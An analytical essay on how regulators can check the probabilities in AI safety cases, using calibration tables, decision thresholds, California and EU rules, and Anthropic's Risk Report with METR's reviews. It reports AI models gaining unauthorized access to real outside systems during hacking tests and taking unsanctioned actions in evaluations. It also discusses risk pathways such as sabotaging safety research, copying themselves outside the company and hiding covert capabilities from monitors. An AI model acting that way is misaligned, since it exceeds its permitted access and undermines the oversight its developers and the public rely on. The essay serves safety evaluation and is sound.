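# Auditing the probability estimates in AI safety cases

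## Safety cases, their probabilities and the regulator's decision

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries have written them for decades. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been trying to adapt them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models. Many of these arguments depend on probabilities. A developer might estimate a 1% chance of a serious failure over the next year, and a regulator has to decide how far to rely on that estimate. An outsider can audit it by following the reasoning in a single safety case from the test results to the estimate. With enough cases, the outsider can also compare the probabilities with what later happened.

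Safety cases grew out of accidents in energy, petrochemicals and transport between the 1960s and the 1980s, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). Companies in these industries had assured safety by following specific design rules, and after the accidents critics objected that the rules gave them little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. Under a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. A list of good practices or completed tests is not enough, because the developer has to explain why those tests show that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and adds that the argument must be "defensible". Some critics say that safety cases produce a false sense of assurance because a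 good one is so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way, though most practitioners think safety cases work.

### A small example

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to an AI assistant that writes and runs code. The failure at issue is that, within twelve months of release, a customer gets the assistant to break into a computer network the customer has no right to enter. A very short safety case might look like this.

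- Top claim: the assistant is safe enough to sell to registered customers for one year, because the probability of a break-in is only 1%.
  - Attempts: there is a 50% chance that some customer makes a serious attempt during the year. The evidence is the developer's record of abuse on an earlier model.
  - Filter: if a customer does try, a filter on requests stops the attempt nine times in ten. The evidence is a report by a red team, specialists whom the developer hired to attack its own system.
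  - Monitoring: if the filter fails, staff who watch the traffic suspend the account in time in four cases out of five. The evidence is a log of unannounced drills.

The 1% comes from multiplying the chances that each thing goes wrong: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. A real safety case has many more branches but the same four parts, which Buhl and colleagues list as objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Scope is the easiest to overlook. This argument covers registered customers, for one year, with the filter and the monitoring switched on. If the developer publishes the model so that anyone can run it without the filter, the 1% no longer applies.

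The safety case here relies mainly on safeguards around a model that could cause the harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this a control argument and places it second in a progression. Developers of weaker systems can argue that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards (an inability argument). Developers of stronger systems will have to argue that the model is trustworthy, meaning that it could get past the safeguards but will not, and eventually they may have to defer to the judgement of AI advisers. This progression matters to auditors because it changes what evidence is available for the probabilities. Drills and red-team exercises yield counts of successes and failures, from which a developer can at least begin to estimate a rate. It is much less clear what one would count to estimate trustworthiness, and Clymer and colleagues think the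 main arguments of that kind will need fundamental research advances.

### Where the probabilities come in

The most visible number is the overall risk, the 1% in the top claim. Clymer and colleagues include it in their definition of a safety case, which has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during deployment is below an acceptable level, "for example, 0.1%". In a sample safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Both figures are illustrative and cover different events and time spans, but the gap of four orders of magnitude suggests how unsettled the subject is. The stated probability is the developer's own figure for the failure.

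Probabilities also attach to single claims further down. Buhl and colleagues want the developer to explain how confident it is in each one. Clymer and colleagues describe a more formal option, in which the developer draws the argument as a flow chart, puts a probability on each box and combines them into a total. The coding assistant shows why this is worth the trouble. The filter's 10% failure rate holds only if the red team attacks roughly as real intruders would. Say the developer is 95% confident of that, and thinks that against cleverer intruders the filter would fail six times in ten. The risk in that worse world is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6%, and the overall figure becomes

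0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 6% = 1.25%.

With only 80% confidence in the red team, the total would be 2%. The test results are identical in all of these calculations, and the total changes only with the judgement about whether the tests mean what they seem to mean. A developer who leaves that judgement out will report 1%.

Finally, the regulator needs a decision threshold, the probability of failure above which it restricts or refuses the system. The threshold depends on how bad the failure would be and on what society would lose by holding the system back, so testing cannot determine it. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes, following civil aviation, where more severe hazards are acceptable only at lower probabilities.

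### Calibration

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. For example, about 2% of the cases given a 2% probability of failure should fail. To check calibration, a reviewer gathers many cases, groups them by stated probability, waits for the outcomes, and counts the failures in each group. The figures below are invented.

| Stated probability | Cases | Failures expected | Failures observed | Observed rate |
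|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 4 | 4 | 1% |
| 2% | 300 | 6 | 12 | 4% |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 10 | 5% |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5% |

The estimates in the 1% and 5% rows are about right. Systems in the 2% row failed twice as often as the developers estimated, and systems in the 10% row failed half as often. These two errors nearly cancel, so a reviewer who looked only at the totals (30 failures expected, 31 observed) would see no problem.

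Some of this may be luck. If the 2% estimate were accurate and the failures were independent, there would still be about a one in fifty chance of twelve or more failures among 300 systems. A single failure doesn't show that a 2% estimate was wrong, because about one in fifty systems with an accurate 2% estimate will fail, so calibration can only be judged across a set of forecasts.

Well-calibrated estimates can also carry very little information. Of the 1,000 systems in the table, 31 failed. A developer who had stated a 3.1% probability of failure for every system would have matched the observed frequency exactly, but those estimates would not have helped the regulator tell the safer systems from the more dangerous ones.

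### A regulator with a 2% threshold

How much a wrong probability matters depends on what the regulator does with it. Consider a hypothetical regulator with two options for each system, to restrict it or to leave it unrestricted. A restriction costs 2 units, mostly in lost use of the system, and the cost is the same whether or not the system would have failed. A failure of an unrestricted system costs 100 units. If the probability of failure is *p*, leaving the system unrestricted has an expected cost of 100*p*, against a certain cost of 2 for restricting it. Restriction is the cheaper option when

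100*p* > 2, that is, when *p* > 2/100 = 2%.

At exactly 2% the two costs are equal, and the regulator leaves the system unrestricted.

The coding assistant passes at 1%. If the developer is only 95% confident in the red team, the figure rises to 1.25% and the assistant still passes. At 80% confidence the figure equals the threshold, and below 80% the regulator ought to restrict the assistant. The decision can therefore depend on the developer's confidence in the red team, a number the developer might never have written down.

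The same arithmetic gives the loss from the errors in the calibration table, if the observed rates are the true ones. The regulator leaves all 300 systems in the 2% row unrestricted. Twelve of them fail, causing 1,200 units of harm, whereas restricting all 300 would have meant a loss of 600. In the 10% row the stated probabilities are off by five percentage points instead of two, but the error causes no loss, because the regulator would restrict a system at 5% as well as at 10%. The developer who stated 3.1% for every system matched the overall failure rate exactly, but that estimate leads the regulator to restrict everything, including the 400 systems that fail only 1% of the time. Restricting those 400 means a loss of 800 units to avoid 400 units of harm.

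The 2% threshold is just the ratio of the two costs, and it suits a failure that is bad but bearable. If a restriction still costs 2 units, a threshold of one in ten million, like the one in the sample by Buhl and colleagues, implies that a failure costs 20 million units. The model also assumes that the regulator knows both costs and cares only about the average outcome, but a real regulator facing an irreversible disaster might well care about more than the average.

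We also assume for now that a restriction prevents the harm but not the recorded failure. For example, a restriction might confine the coding assistant to sealed practice networks. If a customer still got it to complete a break-in, the failure would be recorded, but no real network would be harmed. This assumption is convenient but often false. A regulator that bans a system never learns whether it would have failed, so the table has no outcomes for the systems that looked most dangerous.

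### Law and practice in late 2026

In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. Sometimes one body both reviews and decides. Clymer and colleagues would also have the reviewers weigh an opposing "risk case". After release, they would have auditors keep monitoring the system and withdraw approval if new evidence undermined the safety case.

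Practice lags some way behind this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company doubted that anyone could yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines that followed cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by 18 November the company had made safety cases part of its process and required a review before a model moves from research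 to use by staff, and another before release.

The reviewers are still mostly insiders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal test. Arrangements at other companies looked similar in 2025. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), internal councils at Google DeepMind approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold, and Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and to the trust that helps choose the board. Anthropic has also begun publishing a Risk Report on its models.

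California has gone furthest in legislating on these matters, with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025. According to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the act mainly requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a framework that explains their approach to safety, including their use of national and international standards. A developer can do this without stating any probabilities. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying bargain. Because companies have most of the expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies get powers to verify what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

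On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws on outside reviewers. SB 813 directs California's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has some sensible provisions on independence. For example, an organization may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the findings. The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that after 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California would end up with its own auditing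 rules while national and international standards were still taking shape.

SB 813 states that no company has to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying a model. It does not mention numerical probabilities. Applicants for designation must list the metrics and methods they propose to use, and once designated they must report every year on their methods, governance and funding. The required contents do not include a record of past assessments and how the systems turned out, which is needed to fill in a calibration table. By contrast, an Illinois law of July 2026 requires major frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

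California may follow. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that on 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, two years after he vetoed a tougher bill. The first results came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) confirms that agencies are to fast-track SB 813 and AB 1405. It also proposes state standards, compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals are only recommendations for now, but a state agency with such powers would begin to resemble the hypothetical regulator with the 2% threshold.

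In the European Union, developers of the largest models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable, which is about as close as current rules come to having developers submit a safety case. They must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale, but the Code lets them express the estimate in words or as a position on a risk matrix. Companies tend to treat the Californian and European rules together. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, addresses both and uses "systemic" risk as a common label for the risks they cover.

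Neither the Californian laws nor the Code requires developers to state a numerical probability of failure or provides for comparing such probabilities with outcomes. No AI regulator is publicly known to run calibration checks, although bank supervisors have run comparable checks on banks' own loss forecasts since the 1990s.

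## What a stated probability must specify before it can be checked

A calibration table depends on agreement about which systems failed, but a developer can word a probability so loosely that people could argue about the outcome for years. To prevent this, the safety case must define the failure and specify the time span, the conditions of use and who decides whether the failure happened. The safety case for the coding assistant doesn't specify who decides, and its other terms are less precise than they appear.

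### A checkable claim

The failure in that example is that a customer gets the assistant to break into a network the customer has no right to enter. Suppose the assistant writes the attack code and the customer runs it by hand. The developer will probably argue that the customer broke in, not the assistant, and the victim will probably disagree. When failures are rare, a few such disputes can greatly change the observed rate. In the 1% row of the calibration table, 4 of 400 systems failed. If two of those four are disputed, the observed rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1%, depending on which cases are counted as failures.

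The time span needs two dates, one for the end of the period and a later one for settling the outcome, because failures can take months to come to light. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed three of them on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because the scan had missed a set of transcripts. Anyone who settled a forecast about that model in July would have recorded no failure.

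These incidents also show why the conditions of use matter. The models were running without the safeguards on Anthropic's released products, and the testers had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A probability for the released product wouldn't cover such an event, but a probability for everything the model does inside the company would. Conditions can also change after the claim is made. If the company behind the coding assistant replaces the filter in April, the claim might reasonably lapse, but only if the company announces the change before anyone knows of a failure. Otherwise it could withdraw its worst forecasts after seeing the results.

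A stated probability must also specify who will decide whether the predicted event occurred. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. One complaint says that Anthropic wrote to Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests and were not evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Whether or not that reading was fair, a developer should not make the final decision about whether its own system failed.

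A checkable version of the claim about the coding assistant might state a 1% probability that, between 1 January and 31 December 2027, at least one registered customer will use the assistant to gain access to a network without its owner's consent, whether the assistant or the customer runs the code. The claim would lapse if the developer announced a change to the filter or the monitoring before any failure was known. A panel chosen by the regulator would decide the outcome by 30 June 2028, using the developer's logs and reports from victims, and would count a disputed case as a failure if the developer couldn't produce the logs.

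### Risk and confidence

Developers sometimes state their confidence in a bound on the risk instead of the risk itself, as in "We are 95% sure that the risk is below 1%." This is easy to mistake for a claim that the risk is about 1%. It doesn't determine a single probability of failure until the developer adds how high the risk is in the other 5% of cases, where the bound is wrong.

If the bound has a 95% chance of holding, and the average risk is 0.5% when it does, the overall probability of failure is 0.95 × 0.5%, plus 0.05 times the average risk when the bound is wrong.

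| Average risk if the bound is wrong | Overall probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.58% |
| 10% | 0.98% |
| 30% | 1.98% |
| 60% | 3.48% |

All four rows fit the developer's statement. A regulator with a 2% threshold would leave the system unrestricted in the first three rows and restrict it in the last. If we also drop the assumption about the risk in the 95% case where the bound holds, the overall probability could be anywhere from about 0.05% (no risk when the bound holds, barely over 1% when it doesn't) to 5.95% (a risk of 1% when the bound holds, certain failure when it doesn't). The earlier calculation with 95% confidence in the red team gave a single figure, 1.25%, only because the developer also said how often the filter would fail against cleverer intruders.

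When the risk threshold is very low, doubt about whether the safety argument is correct can outweigh everything else in the estimate. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues uses a limit of one in ten million. A developer might be 99.9% sure of its argument and think the risk is one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. That doubt alone contributes a risk of one in a million, ten times the limit.

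"Confidence" also has a narrower meaning in statistics. If a red team attacks a filter 300 times and never gets through, a statistician can report 95% confidence that the filter fails less than 1% of the time, because a filter with a 1% failure rate would stop 300 independent attacks in a row only about 5% of the time. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this particular filter's failure rate is below 1%, which also depends on what one believed about the filter beforehand.

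A statement of confidence can be checked when the underlying rate can be measured. Another 10,000 attacks would show fairly well whether the filter's failure rate is below 1%, and about 95% of many such bounds given with 95% confidence should hold. But nobody can measure the risk of a one-off failure this way, because there is only one outcome. For a whole system, the regulator should therefore ask for the overall probability, with the confidence statement as part of its derivation.

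### Verbal ratings

Words such as "unlikely" can work as probabilities if someone has defined the range each word covers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%, while American intelligence analysts use it for 5% to 20%. Even under the panel's stricter definition, the probability of a "very unlikely" failure could be several times higher than a 2% threshold.

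Anthropic uses words to rate the risk that its models are misaligned, meaning roughly that they pursue something their developer and users would object to. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that such behavior would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". For a later model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". A reader can't tell from these ratings whether Anthropic thought the risk had risen by 10% or tenfold.

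Anthropic's (2026) system card (the document describing a model's abilities and tests) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 first rated alignment risk "very low" in the body but mistakenly "low" in the summary. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June, then deliberately raised the rating to "low" less than two months later.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

That change came in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of 15 July and comes about as close as any developer has to publishing the full structure of such an argument. The section on misalignment deals mainly with Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model called Model 2. It lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, copying itself to computers outside the company, or undermining decisions in a major government.

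As Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out, Anthropic defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that safeguards fail to prevent. It then splits the harm into three kinds. Known misalignment is what the company has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing would probably expose it, and context-dependent if it appears only under conditions narrow enough for the tests to miss. For each kind,

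expected harm = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unprevented.

The levels that follow from Anthropic's claims look like this.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share unprevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Likely, by definition | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | No level in the claims | Somewhat low |
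| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

None of the eight main claims contains a number or an end date. To see how much that leaves open, measure harm as a share of a full catastrophe costing 100 units, and treat known misalignment as certain to exist. If "low" means 10%, its expected harm is 1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1% of a catastrophe, which is 1 unit. If "low" means 1%, the answer is 0.01 units. If it means 20%, the answer is 4 units, and the regulator from the first section, who restricts a system once the expected harm exceeds 2 units, would restrict the model. The words are the same in all three calculations. (Multiplying factors brings errors of its own, even when each factor has a number.)

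Expected harm is also harder to check than a probability, because a calibration check needs the probability separately from the size of the loss. A 1% chance of losing 100 units and a 0.01% chance of losing 10,000 have the same expected harm, but a reviewer would need far more cases to test the 0.01% estimate.

The table below pairs each claim with an outcome that would count against it. The claims are shortened, and the outcomes are an outsider's reading, not Anthropic's.

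| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | A model carries out a hidden task in a test without the monitors noticing |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Known bad habits cause serious harm, or repeated near misses |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Better tools later find it in Mythos 5 or Model 2 |
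| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Someone finds a situation that reliably sets off dangerous behavior |
| 5. Harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Staff plant realistic attempts at sabotage, and monitoring misses many of them |
| 6. Harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | The same, with a model trained to misbehave everywhere |
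| 7. Threat modeling is sufficient | Serious harm arrives by a route not among the eight pathways |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | An investigation finds that someone tampered with a model's training |

Claims 5 and 6 are the easiest to turn into numbers, because a company can run drills and count the results. Claim 1 is harder. Tests can refute it, but a model that is good at hiding things might also hide that ability, so a clean result is only weak evidence for the claim. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that the model's covert capabilities could be stronger than the company believes, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic admits many of the other claims would fail if this one did.

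Anthropic's definition of misalignment counts a computation inside the model as misaligned if it could influence the output and "a reasonable person with full understanding of the situation" would find it objectionable, even if reaching that understanding took tools that don't exist yet. The definition rightly covers scheming that leaves no visible trace, but no panel could apply it today because nobody has that understanding. Before anyone could check the estimate, the developer would need a second, cruder definition based on what investigators can observe.

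Real events have tested the claims only loosely. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. This doesn't contradict Claim 2, because there was no catastrophe. If Anthropic had predicted that the model would exceed its instructions in fewer than 5% of such runs, the 21% observed would have been strong evidence against the prediction.

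The four earlier incidents bear more directly on Claim 5, part of which is that a misbehaving model would need many attempts and that monitoring would catch at least one. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic noticed the first three incidents only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. This is a fair criticism of how Anthropic monitors its tests, but it is weaker evidence about monitoring of ordinary internal use, which the claim mainly concerns. In the company's favor, Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as severe as these four.

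Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for raising the rating. According to Mowshowitz, the argument still led to "very low", but Anthropic settled on "low" because it had become less certain. Both explanations can be true, and it makes sense to raise a rating because of doubt. Suppose "very low" means 0.1%, and the incidents persuade the company that there is a 5% chance its argument is badly wrong, in which case the risk is 20%. The overall probability becomes 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%. That is about eleven times the original figure, even though the main argument hasn't changed. If Anthropic had given numbers like these, a reviewer could have asked where the 5% and the 20% came from.

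### METR's reviews

On 20 October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but did not alter any conclusions. According to Mowshowitz's summary, they question the methodology but affirm that the risk is low.

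It is hard to know how much Anthropic and METR agree here. If Anthropic's "low" means 0.5% and METR's means 3%, a regulator with a 2% threshold should restrict the model on METR's estimate but not on Anthropic's. This would be a pivotal case, but readers would not see this because both used the same word. METR had far better access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which also accepted "low" for a different risk, so the same question arises there.

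A reviewer can also accept a rating without accepting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research in Anthropic's February report was "very low", but would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the report. In its March review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted several weeks of deployment without major incidents in favor of "very low". This is evidence from outcomes, but it is weak. If the chance of a major incident is 10% a year, spread evenly, there is a 98.8% chance of six weeks without one. If it is 1% a year, the chance is 99.9%. Six weeks without a major incident therefore barely help to distinguish these two rates, though they would be stronger evidence against a rate of one a month. The January incident with an early version of Opus 4.6 was also still undiscovered in March. It happened in testing, not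 deployment, so it doesn't contradict METR, but it shows that a record can lack incidents partly because nobody has looked for them.

### Does the number have any basis?

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute, for the largest risks, our assumption so far that the developer has grounds for a number and only needs to state it properly. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of a reference class of similar drivers. There is no such class for human extinction caused by AI. Nor is there a well-tested theory for calculating its probability, as there is for the path of an asteroid. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on it.

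Choosing a reference class is also a problem for more ordinary failures. For example, a developer's records might show that 2 of 40 earlier coding assistants led to a break-in (5%), that none of the 10 with a similar filter did, and that 2 of 400 AI products of all kinds, including those 40, did (0.5%). Someone has to decide which group to use for the new assistant, and that choice can put the estimate above or below a 2% threshold. The developer at least has these records to draw on, along with red-team results and drills. For unknown pervasive misalignment in a model more capable than any before it, the nearest reference class is earlier models from the same company, which may differ from the new model in the respect that matters.

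The usual reply is that a number can be checked against outcomes wherever it came from. If a developer gives each of 300 systems a 2% chance of failure and 12 fail, the developer has to explain why the rate was 4%, even if the 2% was a hunch. A developer who had only called the systems "low risk" could say that 4% is low. I find this convincing for failures that happen often enough to count, but much less so for catastrophes. Nobody will collect hundreds of outcomes for those, and a good record of predicting break-ins is only weak evidence of good judgement about extinction. Officials might also mistake a guess of 0.1% for a measurement.

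But withholding the number leaves the judgement in place. A regulator who weighs costs as in the first section and leaves a system unrestricted is acting as if the probability of failure were at most 2%. A regulator could avoid this by following another kind of rule, such as requiring particular safeguards regardless of the probability of failure, but whoever writes the rule still has to judge how much the safeguards improve safety.

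A more moderate proposal is to state a range. If a developer really can't choose between 1% and 4%, giving both is more honest than giving 2%. For 300 systems, that range implies roughly 3 to 12 failures, so 30 would be clear evidence against it. But wide ranges are hard to refute, and a range from 0% to 100% can never be wrong. The regulator also needs a rule for ranges that include the threshold. If it always acts on the upper end, it will restrict all 300 systems at a loss of 600 units, even if the true rate is 1% and leaving them alone would have led to a loss of only 300.

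Regulators can also set pass marks that don't involve a probability of failure. For example, they can require that a red team get past the filter no more than once in 100 attempts. Anyone can check the result the same day. Deciding whether a system that passes is safe enough to sell also requires estimating how often real intruders will try and how closely the red team resembles them.

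## Checking how a single safety case arrives at its number

A reviewer can check a stated probability before anyone knows the outcome by redoing the calculation behind it. The developer of the coding assistant reached 1% by multiplying the chance of an attempt by the failure rates of the filter and the monitoring. Multiplying those rates gives too low a figure if the same attacks tend to beat both safeguards, a possibility the safety case doesn't discuss.

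### Claims and safeguards that fail together

A safety case's conclusion might depend on five claims all being true, with the developer 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, meaning that finding one false wouldn't change anyone's confidence in the others, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

A reviewer who can't assume independence can still work out limits. Each claim has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is no more than 5 × 5% = 25%. (Adding the five chances counts a situation with two false claims twice, so the sum may be too high but never too low.) All five are therefore true with a probability of at least 75%, and exactly 75% if no two claims are ever false together. At the other extreme, the five can't all be true more often than any one of them is, so the upper limit is 95%. The probability reaches that limit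 if the claims are always true together or false together. For any number of claims,

1 − (sum of the doubts) ≤ probability that all are true ≤ confidence in the weakest claim,

where the doubt about a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it, and a negative lower limit counts as zero.

Harm gets through a set of safeguards only if all of them fail. If three safeguards are independent and each fails 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of the time. If they aren't independent, that rate can be anywhere from zero, when no attack beats all three, to 10%, when the same attacks beat all three. It can't exceed 10% because all three can't fail together more often than any one of them fails.

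Assuming independence can overstate the figure for the five claims by at most about two percentage points. With the three safeguards, it can make the joint failure rate look 100 times too small, and even a slight overlap between their failures has a large effect. Suppose 1% of attacks use a trick that beats all three safeguards, and the safeguards fail independently against the rest. If each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, it must fail about 9.1% of the time against the other attacks, and the joint failure rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³, or about 1.07%. That is more than ten times the figure under independence, although tests of each safeguard on its own would still show a 10% failure rate.

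The same problem affects the coding assistant. Multiplying by 0.2 is correct if monitoring misses 20% of the attacks *that have already got past the filter*. But the 20% comes from drills, which may have used ordinary attacks. An intruder who can disguise a request well enough to get it past the filter may also be good at getting it past people. If monitoring misses every attack that gets past the filter, the risk is 0.5 × 0.1 × 1, or 5%. The risk exceeds the regulator's 2% threshold once monitoring misses more than 40% of those attacks. The developer could measure this miss rate by testing the monitoring staff with the attacks that the red team got past the filter.

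According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. Anthropic's calculation multiplies probability, harm and the share not prevented, so it has the same weakness if the most harmful behavior is also the hardest to prevent.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

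Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula behind the earlier calculations about doubt in the red team. An expert's calculated risk is only the risk *if the argument is sound*, so the overall probability has to allow for a flaw:

P(failure) = P(failure if sound) × P(sound) + P(failure if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a developer states a risk of one in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1% if it were. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in ten thousand. Even if more tests cut the developer's stated risk to one in a billion, the overall risk would barely change.

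The correction matters much less for larger risks. If the stated probability is 1% and the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the total is at most 1.99%, even if failure is certain when the argument is flawed. That is still under the 2% threshold, so the decision would change only if the reviewer had a more serious doubt about the argument, like the 20% doubt about the red team in the first section.

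The argument fails if any of the five claims is false, so we can use the chance that at least one is false as the chance of a flaw. Suppose the risk is 0.5% when all five are true and 10% otherwise.

| Relation between the claims | Chance that all five are true | Overall probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| All true or all false together | 95% | 0.98% |
| Independent | 77% | 2.65% |
| Never more than one false | 75% | 2.88% |

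A regulator with a 2% threshold would restrict the system based on every row except the top one. But the top row may understate the risk, since an argument with five false claims is probably worse than an argument with one. If the risk were 50% when all five claims are false, the figure in the top row would rise to 2.98%.

Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of a flaw by looking separately at the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, 20 to 40 million years, rested on a flawed theory because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units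 where another expected metric ones. In the coding assistant's safety case, the assumption that the red team attacks as real intruders would is part of the model, and it looks much more doubtful than the arithmetic.

Base rates for flaws exist in some other fields, but not for AI safety cases. One analysis that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Retractions miss many errors, so the true rate of serious flaws is presumably higher. AI safety cases are also new, and their authors usually want a particular answer. A 1% chance of a serious flaw therefore seems optimistic.

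The risk if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate. *Probing the Improbable* gives the example of a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists had used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. Even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. Their corrected calculation put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so a reviewer who finds a flaw still has to estimate how dangerous the system is without relying on the argument.

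In the one-in-a-million example, reducing the risk in the flawed case from 1% to 0.01% lowers the total from about one in 10,000 to one in 500,000. Nobody can measure the risk in the flawed case directly, but the developer should at least state its estimate so that the reviewer can dispute it.

Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated risk is extremely small, a flaw is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than that it is lower, because practically any other value would be higher. That is convincing for one in a million but less so for 1%, especially if the developer chose pessimistic inputs on purpose.

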